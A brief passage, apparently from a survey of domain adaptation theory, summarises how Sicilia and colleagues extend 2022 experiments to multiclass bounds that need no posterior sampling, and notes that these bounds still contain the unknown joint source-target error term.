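Sicilia and colleagues address two limits of the 2022 experiments, the restriction to two labels and the sampling of networks. Some of their multiclass bounds need no sampling from the posterior. These bounds still contain the smallest combined error on source and target, so someone without target labels cannot use them to determine which form is tightest.
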